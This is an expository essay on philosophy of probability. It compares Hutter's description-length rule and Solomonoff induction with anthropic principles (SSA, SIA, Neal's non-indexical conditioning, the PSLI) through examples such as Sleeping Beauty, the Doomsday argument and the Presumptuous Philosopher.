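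To predict anything with this string, an observer has to know its own position in it. Each pattern of n bits occurs with the same frequency, 2^−n, so finding a given pattern typically takes a search of about 2^n positions. Writing down the pattern's position then takes about n bits, which makes the address as long as the record itself. Hutter concludes that the counting program on its own is a theory of nothing, and that together with the address it is the longest of the theories under comparison. One could shorten s by having it work out the record from the laws of physics and then look it up in the string, but this would only move the physics from q to s, and the lookup would serve no purpose.

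The point affects other ways of reasoning about which universe one is in. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber compares the prior probabilities of the universes that contain a particular observer. That calculation has no term for the observer's location within the universe. The counting program would rank extremely high unless some further condition excluded it, because its output contains a record of everyone.

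A program that runs all other programs is a less extreme case. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (Schmidhuber, 1997) describes one that gives the first program every second step, the next program every second one of the remaining steps, and so on, so that each program gets as much time as it needs. If a program can generate our universe, this one generates it too, along with all the others. To make predictions, s must specify which program generates our universe. That takes as many bits as an ordinary theory of physics, so the total is only a constant longer than the ordinary theory.

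By the same reasoning, the rule determines the total length much more firmly than the division between q and s. Moving the physics of any good pair into s, leaving q almost empty, changes the total by only a few bits. Hutter remarks that one might treat a substantial q in the best pair as evidence for an objective world. This would be weak evidence, because a few bits either way could depend on the choice of universal machine. The division doesn't affect the forecast, since both versions print the same data.

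### What it costs to find one person

Locating an observer takes a longer description in a larger universe, but the length grows only with the logarithm of the number of places to look. Hutter estimates this length by listing stars in order of formation, and then listing planets and people.

| What s picks out | Number of candidates | Location cost |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun, among all stars that have ever existed | 3 × 10^22 | 75 bits |
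| The Earth, among the Sun's planets | 8 | 3 bits |
| One person, among all people alive | 7 billion | 33 bits |

The total is 111 bits. Giving the observer's coordinates instead, with position in the observable universe to the nearest metre and time to the nearest second, would take about 330 bits.

For comparison, Hutter guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, which gives a range of 16,000 to 160,000 bits. If a theory adds 3 × 10^22 stars to the world but shortens the program by ten characters, at eight bits each, it saves enough bits to specify which star is the Sun. It can therefore be reasonable to believe in an enormous universe in which we have no special place.

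The 111 bits don't cover everything in s. A simulation of particles doesn't label its stars and people, so s must contain a way of recognising them or use coordinates. It must also turn the motions of particles into the observer's data. Hutter includes these tasks in s but gives no figures for them, and they could easily take more bits than the location. Most of these instructions are the same for two people in the same world, such as Bob and Sally, so their totals differ little. But the instructions may differ a great deal between two theories of physics, as they did for Cai's two bridges.

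Hutter applies the rule to the old dispute about the planets, taking as data all the astronomical tables available in 1600. The geocentric model puts the Earth at the centre and describes the tables almost directly, so its s is simple. The heliocentric model has simpler motions, but its s must convert positions around the Sun into positions seen from the Earth. If the two models fit the tables equally well, the heliocentric one is better exactly when

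Length(q, geocentric) − Length(q, heliocentric) > Length(s, heliocentric) − Length(s, geocentric)

Suppose the geocentric model needs 5,000 bits for q and 200 for s, while the heliocentric model needs 3,000 and 700. The heliocentric model's simpler motions save 2,000 bits and its conversion adds 500, so it is 1,500 bits shorter overall. Only 3 of those 500 bits specify which planet is ours.

Neither model fits the tables exactly, so each needs a list of corrections, which counts toward the model's total length. Copernicus's first version was simpler than the geocentric model but predicted no better. After Kepler improved it, it also needed a shorter list of corrections.

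### Theories that leave some data to chance

Quantum theory gives only probabilities for many events, so Hutter extends the rule to programs that compute probabilities. Q assigns a probability to each possible universe, and S gives the probability of the observer's data in each one. Together they give the data a probability P(o), the sum of S(o|u) × Q(u) over all universes u. One then minimises

Length(Q) + Length(S) − log2 P(o)

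The last term is the theory's total logarithmic loss on the past data, which is roughly the number of bits someone who already had the theory would need to write the data down.

Hutter's example is a string of the binary digits of pi, beginning 11001001. The theory that these are tosses of a fair coin is very short, but each digit adds one bit to its last term. The theory that they are digits of pi has a longer program and a last term of zero. If the program for pi is 200 bits longer, the pi theory becomes the better one after 200 digits.

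On this measure, quantum randomness adds a huge number of bits to every modern theory of physics. If all the theories give the same probabilities for the random events, this number is the same for each and doesn't affect the choice. A theory that predicted the events would do far better. Schmidhuber suggests that the apparent randomness comes from a short program, like a computer's random-number generator, and that physicists should look for hidden regularities in the timing of neutron decays. *Quantum Measurements Cannot be Proved to be Random* (2010) argues that it is impossible to prove that no such program exists. But nobody has found one, and an ideal predictor has to handle data that look like fair coin tosses.

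### Quantum coin flips

Some people have doubted that a predictor that favours simplicity can do this. A million fair coin flips almost always produce a string that no much shorter program can print. There are 2^1,000,000 possible strings but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be printed by a program more than 20 bits shorter.

The essay *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* turns this into an objection. An observer has seen a million flips of a quantum coin, and they look fair. The Born rule, which gives the probabilities of quantum outcomes, implies that all 2^1000 possible results of the next thousand flips are equally likely. The universal distribution seems to give different probabilities. Any program that fits the data must already account for the first million flips, so the essay argues that a program that then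 prints only heads should have much more weight than one that prints another thousand patternless bits. A hundred simple programs of this kind would outweigh all the others.

The simple programs should be compared with all the patternless ones together, not with each one individually. A universal machine can be given an instruction, say 10 bits long, to copy whatever bits come after it. Each patternless continuation then has a program made up of that instruction, the million flips so far and a thousand more bits. Each of these programs has a tiny weight, but there are 2^1000 of them, so their total weight equals that of the instruction followed by the first million flips alone.

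A program that switches to heads also contains the million flips, plus instructions for printing heads and a statement of when to switch. Writing the number one million so that the machine can detect where it ends takes about 30 bits. If the remaining instructions take 15, the switching program is 35 bits longer than the copying instruction and the flips, so it has about 34 billion times less weight. Even a hundred such programs make almost no difference.

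The objection is partly right. The predictor does give a thousand heads a probability of around 2^−35 instead of the Born rule's 2^−1000, but this seems sensible because the device might break.

*(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) proves in general that one can rewrite M as a mixture of probability distributions. Every program for the universal machine consists of a code for some simpler machine followed by the input for that machine. Grouping the programs by code gives one distribution per code, and distributions with shorter codes get larger weights. The fair coin is one of the simplest distributions in the mixture.

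The essay accepts that M can differ from the fair-coin distribution only by a constant factor, but argues that experiments should have revealed this factor and haven't. However, the factor applies to the whole string of flips, not to each flip. With a 10-bit instruction, even an endless run of flips could not favour the fair coin over M by more than 1,024 to 1.

A commenter on a companion essay, *Born rule or universal prior?*, adds that someone who took such evidence as a reason to move towards the fair coin must have started with a mixture of the fair coin and M, and that this mixture is itself a universal prior. The essay's author withdrew the argument, explaining that it had treated the universal prior as a mixture of programs that each print one endless string.

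### Noise and branches

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics seems to get rid of the random bits. Every outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of a single wavefunction that changes according to a fixed equation. Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, imagines an experimenter called Angélica who measures n silver atoms, each of which may turn out up or down. A short program can describe the final wavefunction, which contains every possible record of her results, but describing one particular record takes n bits. If the wavefunction instead collapses to a single outcome at random, each measurement adds one bit to the description of the world.

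Under Hutter's rule the two accounts have about the same total description length. The n bits are in the term −log2 P(o) if there is collapse, and in s, which must specify the observer's branch, if there are branches. Computing all universes takes less information than computing one, which Schmidhuber regards as an attraction of such theories, but this is no advantage for a predictor because its data come from a single branch. Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, likewise replies to Tegmark that only the information apparent within a branch is relevant to physics. He compares the wavefunction to Borges's Library of Babel, where a simple rule describes the whole collection but a single book may need a very long description.

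The description lengths match only if s describes branches in a suitable code. Suppose the wavefunction assigns a probability of 90% to the outcome "up" and 10% to "down". If s uses one bit to name each outcome, a million measurements take a million bits, and the two outcomes get equal weight. Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application*, discusses this conflict between counting worlds and the Born rule, which calculates probabilities from the squared sizes of the wavefunction's components. A code that follows the Born rule uses 0.15 bits for each "up" and 3.32 for each "down". It needs about 469,000 bits for a typical run, so the total description is shorter unless the code's extra instructions are over half a million bits long. The predictor would therefore learn to use the Born rule from its data, but a short description of the wavefunction doesn't by itself explain why the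 rule holds.

### Occam's razor from random programs

So far, the preference for short programs has been an assumption. Hutter offers a justification based on earlier work by Schmidhuber. He assumes that every computable universe exists and that we are in a random one of them, at a random location. He calls this random choice the universal self-sampling assumption. To make it precise, he treats every program of up to L bits as equally likely to be the one that generates our universe, and then lets L grow without limit.

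Suppose the shortest program that fits our data has l bits. The machine ignores anything written after the end of a program, so one can add any string of up to L − l bits without changing the output. This gives about 2^(L−l) programs that fit the data. A theorem of algorithmic information theory says that there can't be many more than this, because if a great many long programs had the same output, there would also have to be a program shorter than l bits. The same count works for the data followed by one particular future. If the shortest program for both together has l′ bits, about 2^(L−l′) programs fit. Dividing the second count by the first gives

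P(future, given the data) ≈ 2^−(l′ − l)

If L is 100, and the shortest programs for two possible futures have 40 and 50 bits, then about 2^60 programs lead to the first future and 2^50 to the second. The first is about a thousand times more likely, and the ratio stays the same as L grows. This result doesn't depend on assuming that a short program is more likely than a long one, and nearly all the programs counted have close to L bits. Simple universes are more likely because their shortest programs leave more room for added bits. *Why Occam's Razor* derives a similar preference from a uniform distribution over infinite strings, on the grounds that an observer can read only a finite part of a string.

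The result depends on counting programs rather than universes. All 2^60 programs in the example may generate the same universe, and if we count that universe only once, its advantage disappears. If we count every history of n bits once, then half of those that match our past continue with a 0 and half with a 1, so we can learn nothing from experience. Hutter considers and rejects this uniform distribution over histories because it assumes that the world has no structure. That is a good reason to want a different distribution, but it doesn't show that a universe is more likely when more programs generate it. As L grows, Hutter's probabilities approach M, so anyone who doubts the weights in M has the same reason to doubt the universal self-sampling assumption.

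### Random places and random observers

Hutter says that universal self-sampling differs crucially from anthropic self-sampling, which assumes that one is equally likely to be any of the observers in the world. Universal self-sampling includes every location, living or dead, so it doesn't need a definition of an observer. The proof can't support this comparison, though, because it assumes for simplicity that s copies the whole of u, which means the observer sees the entire universe and has no location to sample.

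We can test the claim by adding locations back to the calculation. Suppose two worlds are initially equally likely and each contains a trillion places. The first has one place that holds an observer with exactly our data, and the second has a thousand. A random place in the second world is a thousand times more likely to match our data, so the data favour that world by 1,000 to 1. If we are in the second world, we are equally likely to be any of the thousand observers. Sampling observers instead of places would give the same probabilities within that world, since our data rule out the places without observers.

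Places without observers affect the comparison between worlds. If we add 999 trillion places of empty space to the second world, its advantage vanishes, although nothing about its observers has changed. Sampling only observers would avoid this. Hutter is right that the two assumptions differ, but the difference isn't an improvement if "random location" means every place is equally likely.

Another possibility is to choose s as a random program, as Hutter chooses q. Locations with shorter descriptions then have more weight. Making the world a thousand times larger by adding empty space lengthens the shortest description by about 10 bits if that description uses coordinates, but not if it counts people and stops at a certain one. This version is completely formal, as Hutter says his assumption is, and it fits the rule of minimising Length(q) + Length(s), but it no longer treats all locations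 as equally likely. The UDASSA proposal gives observer-moments weights of this kind.

### One shortest pair or all of them

Hutter's rule selects a single pair, whereas Solomonoff induction keeps every program that fits the data. The difference matters most when the predictor is unsure who it is. Suppose that before noon the shortest pair that reads out Bob's data totals 16,050 bits and the shortest for Sally's totals 16,051. The rule selects Bob's pair and forecasts red with certainty, so if the predictor is Sally, its loss is infinite. If we keep both pairs and weight them by length, Bob's gets twice the weight of Sally's because it is one bit shorter, and the forecast gives red a probability of 2/3. The loss is then 0.58 bits if the predictor is Bob and 1.58 bits if it is Sally.

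Hutter recognises a version of this problem, in which the programs that lead to completely different predictions may be nearly as numerous as those equivalent to the shortest program. He suggests avoiding it by keeping all the theories and weighting them by length.

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, compare the two methods for theories that give probabilities. At each step, one predictor uses only the theory with the largest product of prior weight and probability of the data, and the other uses the whole mixture. If the true theory is among the candidates, both predictors' forecasts converge to the true probabilities. But if the true theory has prior weight w, the expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture, while the bound for the single best theory is of order 1/w. With a weight of 2^−20, the bounds are about 14 and a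 million. Poland and Hutter prove that the larger bound can't be much improved in general, even if every candidate theory describes a coin with a fixed bias.

Scientists have good reason to work with their best theory because they can't compute the mixture, but an ideal predictor can. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, therefore replaces the single shortest pair with a sum over programs. He also takes the data to be states of the whole brain instead of signals from the senses, because damage to the visual cortex can change what someone experiences while the signals from their eyes stay the same.

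The sum changes how copies affect the forecast. A world might contain a thousand people with exactly Bob's memories, whose screens are about to show different colours. Hutter's rule uses only the one who is easiest to find, whereas all thousand contribute to the mixture's probabilities for the next colour.

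## Rules that count indistinguishable observers equally

Suppose that 600 of the thousand people with Bob's memories are about to see red and the other 400 blue. The obvious forecast is 60% for red, which gives everyone the same weight, regardless of how long a program must be to find them. The philosopher Adam Elga defended this kind of forecast in 2004 with a rule quoted in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021): "Similar centered worlds deserve equal credence". Two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and the observers they mark can't tell which of the two they are. *Against Self-Location* challenges the rule in cases where the uncertainty is purely self-locating.

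Elga's rule divides a world's probability among the people in it, but it doesn't determine how much probability the world should have. This matters when the possible worlds contain different numbers of people. If a coin toss decided whether to create one Bob or a thousand, a Bob who knows this might think that there are probably a thousand Bobs, or that the chances are still even.

### Random members of a reference class

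In the chapter *Anthropic Principles*, Bostrom begins with a problem about very large universes. Black holes emit particles at random, and there is a tiny chance that the particles will form a human brain in any given state, so in an infinite universe brains in every possible state will appear somewhere. Two theories of such a universe might differ on the temperature of the cosmic background radiation, with one putting it at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, which is what we measure, and the other at 3.1 degrees. On both theories somebody is certain to observe a reading of 2.7, so the fact that somebody has observed it favours neither.

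To recover the obvious verdict, Bostrom proposes the self-sampling assumption (SSA). It tells an observer to reason as if it were a random member of its reference class, which is a set of observers that the assumption leaves open. Let C(w) be the number of observers in the class in world w, and D(w) the number of them who have my data. Then

SSA: P(w, given my data) is proportional to P(w) × D(w) / C(w)

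Each world's probability is this product divided by the total for all worlds, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Most observers who measure the radiation get 2.7 degrees if that is its actual temperature, but very few do if it is actually 3.1 degrees. My own reading of 2.7 therefore favours the theory that the radiation is at 2.7 degrees.

The self-indication assumption (SIA) multiplies the prior probability of each world by C(w) before SSA is applied. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, points out that C(w) then cancels:

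SIA with SSA: P(w, given my data) is proportional to P(w) × D(w)

The choice of reference class no longer matters, as long as the class includes everyone with my data. People usually mean this combination when they say SIA. It favours worlds in proportion to the number of observers in my situation.

Neal would rather do without either assumption. His rule, full non-indexical conditioning, treats my data as the plain fact that someone has exactly my memories, down to the most trivial. The fact is non-indexical because it doesn't mention me. The formula is ordinary Bayesian updating:

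Non-indexical conditioning: P(w, given my data) is proportional to P(w) × P(someone in w has exactly my data)

Suppose a world contains n observers and each has an independent probability ε of ending up with my exact memories. The probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is close to nε when nε is far below 1. Human memories are so detailed that ε is tiny. A world with twice as many observers is therefore about twice as likely to contain someone with my memories, so the rule agrees with SIA.

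### Sleeping Beauty

Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after giving her a drug that erases her memory of Monday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads?

SSA gives the answer 1/2 if the reference class is her own awakenings. Every awakening in either world has the same data, so D(w)/C(w) is 1 for both heads and tails. David Lewis defended this answer by arguing that she has learned nothing, since she already knew that she would wake. SIA gives 1/3, because tails produces two awakenings like hers and heads produces only one.

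Non-indexical conditioning also gives 1/3. Neal remarks that no two awakenings are exactly alike, since a fly might crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Beauty's exact experience has twice as many chances to occur if she wakes twice rather than once.

In Elga's argument for 1/3, Beauty learns that it is Monday. The experimenters could just as well toss the coin that night, so she should now give heads a probability of 1/2. If she started with 1/3 for each of the three possible awakenings, ruling out Tuesday gives her 1/2. If she started with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for each tails awakening, it gives her 2/3 for heads, even though the coin is fair and may not have been tossed yet. According to Neal, Bostrom keeps the answer at 1/2 both before and after the news by holding that the news changes Beauty's reference class, which means she isn't updating in the usual way.

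Neal also gives Beauty a companion, the Prince, who wakes on both days however the coin lands. When he wakes and sees that Beauty is awake, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake under tails but only half as likely to under heads. Beauty can talk to him and has the same information, so it would be strange for her to disagree. Under SSA, they can agree if they share a reference class, but the answer then depends on who else is in that class.

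| Awakenings in the reference class | Beauty's probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Beauty's only | 1/2 |
| Beauty's and the Prince's | 2/5 |
| Those of a very large number of people | about 1/3 |

Another of Neal's examples involves no memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin to decide whether to have a child with one of two women (heads) or with each of them (tails). If it lands heads, he picks the woman whose city comes first in a guidebook he hasn't read. His child, who hasn't read it either, wonders whether they have a half-sibling. The child's mother had a 1/2 chance of having a child under heads and was certain to have one under tails, so the child should give heads a probability of 1/3.

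This supports the answer of 1/3, but Neal's own rule gives that answer in Beauty's case only because of the fly. Suppose that Beauty is a computer program that has exactly the same experience at each awakening. Someone is then certain to have this experience whether the coin lands heads or tails, so non-indexical conditioning gives heads a probability of 1/2. Now suppose the program also reads one random bit, chosen afresh at each awakening. If it reads a 0, the probability that a 0 occurs at some awakening is 1/2 under heads and 3/4 under tails, so the probability of heads falls to 2/5. The same is true if it reads a 1. In general, if the program's exact experience has probability ε at each awakening, the rule gives heads a probability of 1/(3 − ε).

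After ten random bits, the program's probability for heads is almost exactly 1/3. But before reading the first bit, the program could already predict that it would lower this probability whichever bit came. A good forecaster who expects such a change should make it immediately. SIA avoids this problem because it gives 1/3 both before and after the bits are read.

### The Doomsday argument and the width of the class

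The Doomsday argument applies SSA to one's place in human history. Suppose you are about the 60-billionth human, and you initially think a total of 100 billion humans is as likely as 100 trillion. If the reference class is all humans, your birth rank has a probability of one in 100 billion on the shorter history and one in 100 trillion on the longer, so SSA makes the longer history a thousand times less likely. SIA cancels this shift exactly, because the longer history has a thousand times as many people. Neal objects that the argument depends on who belongs to the reference class. If the extra people in the longer history would all have computers implanted in their brains, and such people don't count, the shift disappears, so the probability that humanity colonises the galaxy would depend on whom we call human.

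In *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) tries to keep SSA and avoid the Doomsday argument by giving different observer-moments different reference classes. Each observer-moment that has the evidence gets a weight equal to the prior probability of its world divided by the number of observer-moments in that world that belong to its reference class. The probability of a hypothesis is the total weight of the observer-moments for whom it is true, divided by the total weight of all those that have the evidence.

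But the class can't be as narrow as possible. Bostrom considers a class of only those observer-moments who can't tell themselves apart from me. All of them have my data, so D(w)/C(w) is 1 in every world that contains any of them. A reading of 2.7 then again fails to favor either theory of the background radiation, because both worlds contain people with that reading. Bostrom concludes that the right class lies somewhere between this one and the class of all observers, but leaves open exactly where.

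### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story set in 2100. Physicists have narrowed their search for a final theory to two candidates that seem about equally plausible. One implies that the universe contains 10^24 observers and the other that it contains 10^36, a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them the experiment is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

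If the same fraction of observers has our data on both theories, SSA leaves the odds even. SIA supports the philosopher's conclusion that the larger universe is more likely. If the physicists ran an experiment that gives the wrong result one time in a million, and the result favoured the smaller universe, SIA would still favour the larger one by a million to one.

Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to treat oneself as a random sample from all the observers who might have existed, because only observers who do exist can think of themselves as samples. One's existence is therefore no evidence that there are many other observers. It is evidence only against theories on which there would probably be no observers at all.

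Neal replies that it matters why one theory has more observers. Marochnik proposed in 1983 that planets like the Earth can form only in a narrow band of the galaxy. Suppose that the band contains a tenth of the stars, and that the rival theory, on which such planets form everywhere, is equally plausible at first. Under SIA, the odds start at ten to one for the rival. They return to even when astronomers find that the Sun is in the band, because that was certain on Marochnik's theory and had a probability of 1/10 on the rival. Under SSA, the odds start even and end at ten to one for Marochnik's theory. SIA seems to get this case right, because finding ourselves on a planet in the band shouldn't tell us that there are no such planets outside it, just as finding a species of fish in a nearby acidic lake doesn't tell you whether it also lives in other lakes.

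SSA can also be presumptuous. There are about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans on Earth. If the reference class is all intelligent observers, then under SSA your being human is overwhelming evidence that bacteria aren't intelligent. Under SIA and non-indexical conditioning, it doesn't change the probability that bacteria are intelligent, because intelligent bacteria would not have your memories.

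Neal's defence is weaker for theories that differ in the size of the universe, as those in Bostrom's story do. He thinks we can't draw a clear conclusion from such cases, because we have no sound basis for prior probabilities about the size or shape of the universe. An ideal predictor can't give this reply if it already has a prior, such as one based on program length.

A more serious problem is that SIA gives no probabilities with that prior, because it has to divide by the sum of weight times observers over all programs, and that sum is infinite. A slightly longer program can produce vastly more copies of the same observers, since some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Changing a program to make 10^(10^100) copies of our world instead of 10^100 might take 20 bits, which divides its weight by about a million but multiplies the number of observers by far more. Some programs of each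 length make so many copies that the sum is infinite even if every world in it is finite.

Non-indexical conditioning avoids this, because the probability that someone has my data can't exceed 1. For the same reason, it stops agreeing with SIA in very large worlds. Take Bostrom's two theories, and suppose that each observer has a 10^−30 probability of having my exact data. In the smaller universe, the probability that someone has my data is about one in a million. In the larger one, there are about a million such people, so the probability is practically 1. The rule therefore favours the larger universe by a million to one, while SIA favours it by a trillion to one. If each observer's probability were 10^−12, someone would be practically certain to have my data in both universes, and the odds would stay even.

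Neal estimates that there are about 10^(30 billion) possible sets of human memories. A universe would need roughly that many observers to be likely to contain a duplicate of you, but a generous estimate of the number in the part of the universe we can see is 10^42. In universes large enough to contain duplicates, the rule can't distinguish the theory with radiation at 2.7 degrees from the one with 3.1, because someone with your exact memories exists under both. Neal recommends ignoring infinite universes for now.

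This may be sensible advice for cosmologists, but an ideal predictor also has to consider the short program that runs all other programs. Under non-indexical conditioning, data can never count against that program, because the rule has no counterpart to Hutter's penalty for locating the observer. The rule also doesn't determine which colour Bob should expect if some of his duplicates will see red and others blue.

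### The Principle of Self-Locating Indifference

Azhar and colleagues choose the narrowest possible reference class to avoid having to decide, for example, whether Neanderthals belong in it. They define an observer's subjective state, S, as everything it believes at an instant about itself and its surroundings, including its memories. These beliefs may be false, so an astronomer and a brain in a vat can share a subjective state, and neither can tell at that instant which of them it is.

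They assume a theory complete enough to list every possible universe U in full detail and to give each a third-person probability, Pcos(U). They then imagine a very long list of universes, called the ensemble, with each entry chosen at random according to these probabilities. A universe with a probability of 2/3 will fill about two thirds of the list. Under the Principle of Self-Locating Indifference (PSLI), an observer calculates probabilities about itself as if it were equally likely to be any of the observer-instants in the ensemble that share its subjective state.

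Let n(U, S) be the number of observer-instants in universe U with subjective state S, and n(U, S, A) the number of those for whom some statement A is true. The first-person probability of A is

P(A, given S) = the sum of Pcos(U) × n(U, S, A) / the sum of Pcos(U) × n(U, S)

with both sums over all the universes that the theory allows. If A is the statement that one lives in a particular universe, this becomes

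P(U, given S) = Pcos(U) × n(U, S) / the sum of Pcos(U) × n(U, S)

In their example, a theory allows two universes. The first has a probability of 1/3 and contains one observer in state S, who will have a heart attack within a day. The second has a probability of 2/3 and contains two observers in state S, one of whom will have a heart attack within a day. A list of 300 universes drawn with these probabilities would contain, on average, 100 copies of the first and 200 of the second.

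| Universe | Entries in the list | Observers in state S | Heart attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Total | 300 | 500 | 300 |

Of the 500 observers, 300 have a heart attack, so each should expect one with a probability of 60%. Each should also assign a probability of 80% to living in the second universe, although the theory gives that universe a probability of only 2/3. Hartle and his collaborators instead weight each universe by its third-person probability alone, provided it contains at least one matching observer. On their method, the probability of a heart attack would be 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2, or about 67%.

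In Sleeping Beauty, heads has one matching awakening and tails has two, so the PSLI gives 1/3.

Bostrom's objection to very narrow classes doesn't defeat the principle, because observers in the class need to share a state only before a measurement, and they may then get different results. Theories can therefore differ in the fraction of the class they predict will read 2.7. For results already known, Azhar and colleagues suggest reasoning as if the discovery had not yet been made, which widens the class to include everyone who shared our memories up to then.

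Their argument for weighting universes by observers is a general form of Elga's. Suppose a theory gives equal probabilities to two universes, one with a million observers in my state and the other with one. Someone numbers the observers in each universe and tells me that I am number 1. Each universe contains exactly one observer with that number, so Azhar and colleagues assume that I should then find the two universes equally likely. They also assume that, before I learn my number, I am equally likely to have any number from 1 to a million if I am in the crowded universe. At that point, being in the crowded universe is therefore a million times as likely as being number 1 there, and so a million times as likely as being in the other universe.

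A defender of SSA would deny that the universes are equally likely once I know my number. Number 1 is the only possibility in the small universe and one of a million in the crowded one, so under SSA, learning that I am number 1 favours the small universe by a million to one. The same disagreement arises over what Beauty should think when she hears that it is Monday. Elga's answer seemed better there, which gives some support to the assumption here.

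### Rival theories and rival outcomes

Azhar and colleagues say that this weighting "does not commit us to" SIA, which they reject because of the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment. They weight by observers when working out what a single theory predicts, but not when choosing between theories.

Suppose two rival theories each have a prior probability of 1/2. One predicts with certainty a small universe containing a thousand observers in my state, and the other predicts with certainty a large universe containing a trillion times as many. The number of observers appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each theory's formula, so it cancels. The theories remain equally likely until they predict different results for some experiment.

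Now suppose there is only one theory, in which a quantum event soon after the big bang produces either universe with probability 1/2. The formula for P(U, given S) then favours the large universe by a trillion to one. If an experiment that errs once in a million times indicates that the universe is small, I should believe the result by a million to one if the theories are rivals, but disbelieve it by the same odds if there is only one theory.

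| Rule | Sleeping Beauty: heads | Large against small universe: rival theories | Large against small universe: one theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| SIA | 1/3 | a trillion to 1 | a trillion to 1 |
| Non-indexical conditioning | 1/3 | a trillion to 1 | a trillion to 1 |
| PSLI | 1/3 | 1 to 1 | a trillion to 1 |

(The entry of 1/2 assumes that only Beauty's awakenings are in the class, and the entries for non-indexical conditioning assume that exact duplicates are unlikely.)

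One can defend the difference by distinguishing two kinds of prior. Pcos is a third-person probability, which an observer has to convert before using it. In their discussion of Boltzmann brains, Azhar and colleagues write each theory's prior as a first-person probability, given S. Such a prior already takes into account that the observer exists in state S, so multiplying it by the number of observers would count that fact twice. On this reading, they are right that the PSLI doesn't entail SIA, because the PSLI doesn't restrict the priors.

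However, the physicists in Bostrom's story find the two theories equally plausible because of symmetry, which has nothing to do with who exists to consider them. Their prior is therefore a third-person judgement, just like the 50% for the quantum event. If one has to convert the 50% for the event, it is hard to see why the physicists may use their prior without converting it too.

The numbering argument also applies to theories. If each theory predicts one universe, someone can number the observers in both and tell me that I am number 1. The theories were equally plausible, and each contains one observer who fits. Anyone who accepts that this news leaves two outcomes equally likely needs a reason to deny the same for two theories. Without one, the same arithmetic gives odds of a trillion to one. Neal notes that in puzzles of this kind one can replace a coin toss with an unknown mathematical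 fact, such as whether the 1,341,735th digit of pi is even. If this digit determined the size of the universe, a complete theory would allow only one universe, but we would not know which. The PSLI would then leave the probability of a large universe at 50%, but if a coin had determined the size, it would make us almost certain that the universe was large.

The result can even depend on how one sorts the possibilities into theories. Suppose there are three possible worlds. Worlds X and Y are small, with prior probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4. World Z has a prior probability of 1/4 and a trillion times as many observers in my state. If we weight by observers only within theories, the probability of Z is as follows.

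| Grouping | Probability of Z |
|---|---|
| Three theories, with one world each | 25% |
| One theory that predicts X, and one that allows Y or Z | 50% |
| One theory that allows all three | almost 100% |

An ideal predictor cannot appeal to physics for the right way to group possibilities into theories, as a scientist might, because its prior is a single weighting over everything that might be the case. The universal distribution gives the same forecasts whether one writes it as a mixture of single strings, which treats each possibility as a separate theory, or as a mixture of probability distributions, which treats many possibilities as outcomes of one theory.

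At least for this predictor, then, the distinction between theories and outcomes doesn't justify treating them differently. It has to weight both by observers, or neither. If it weights both, it is using SIA, and with a prior based on program length the total weight is infinite. If it weights neither, it is using the method of Hartle and his collaborators, which gives Beauty a probability of 1/2 for heads. She must then either move to 2/3 when she hears that it is Monday or stop updating by Bayes' theorem.

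## Whether an observer may assume it is typical

Under SSA, SIA and the PSLI, an observer reasons as if it had been selected at random from a group, but the group differs among the three. In *Are We Typical?*, Hartle and Srednicki (2007) object to assuming any random selection. They point out that we know we exist but have no evidence that any process selected us. They call it the "selection fallacy" to calculate as if one had.

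Their case also depends on the view that scientists should judge a theory by the probability it gives to our data. By "our data" they mean everything that humanity, treated as a single gatherer of information, has recorded, down to the description of every leaf. What other observers see, and how many there are, makes no difference unless those observers have exactly the same data as we do. Even then, we know only that our data occur at least once.

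### Humans and Jovians

Suppose one theory of how life develops predicts a thousand intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere for every human, and a rival theory predicts none. If we assume we are typical of intelligent beings in the solar system, the first theory gives us a probability of only 1/1,001 of being human. Our being human would then be strong evidence that Jupiter is uninhabited, without anyone having looked there, a conclusion Hartle and Srednicki consider absurd.

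They trace the error to a single factor, H/(H + J), where H is the number of humans and J the number of Jovians. The argument multiplies the theory's probability for these numbers by this factor, which is the chance that a random draw from both populations yields a human. This would be right if someone had drawn one being from the solar system and announced the result. But all that happened is that some beings on Earth noticed that they existed, called themselves humans and counted themselves. Nobody has counted the Jovians. The correct calculation therefore fixes H at the observed figure and adds up the probabilities for every possible J, so the Jovians make no difference.

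They add that if noticing one's species were a random draw, the paper's two human authors would have to apply the factor twice. This is less convincing, because a defender of typicality can reply that the second author adds almost nothing. Anyone who works with a human on Earth is nearly certain to be human too.

The parable is a good objection to SSA with a wide reference class, but other rules avoid it. *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017) recommends Neal's non-indexical conditioning, under which the Jovians don't matter because none of them has our data. Garriga and Vilenkin instead use SIA in *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007). SIA multiplies the odds of the Jovian theory by 1,001, which cancels the factor of 1/1,001.

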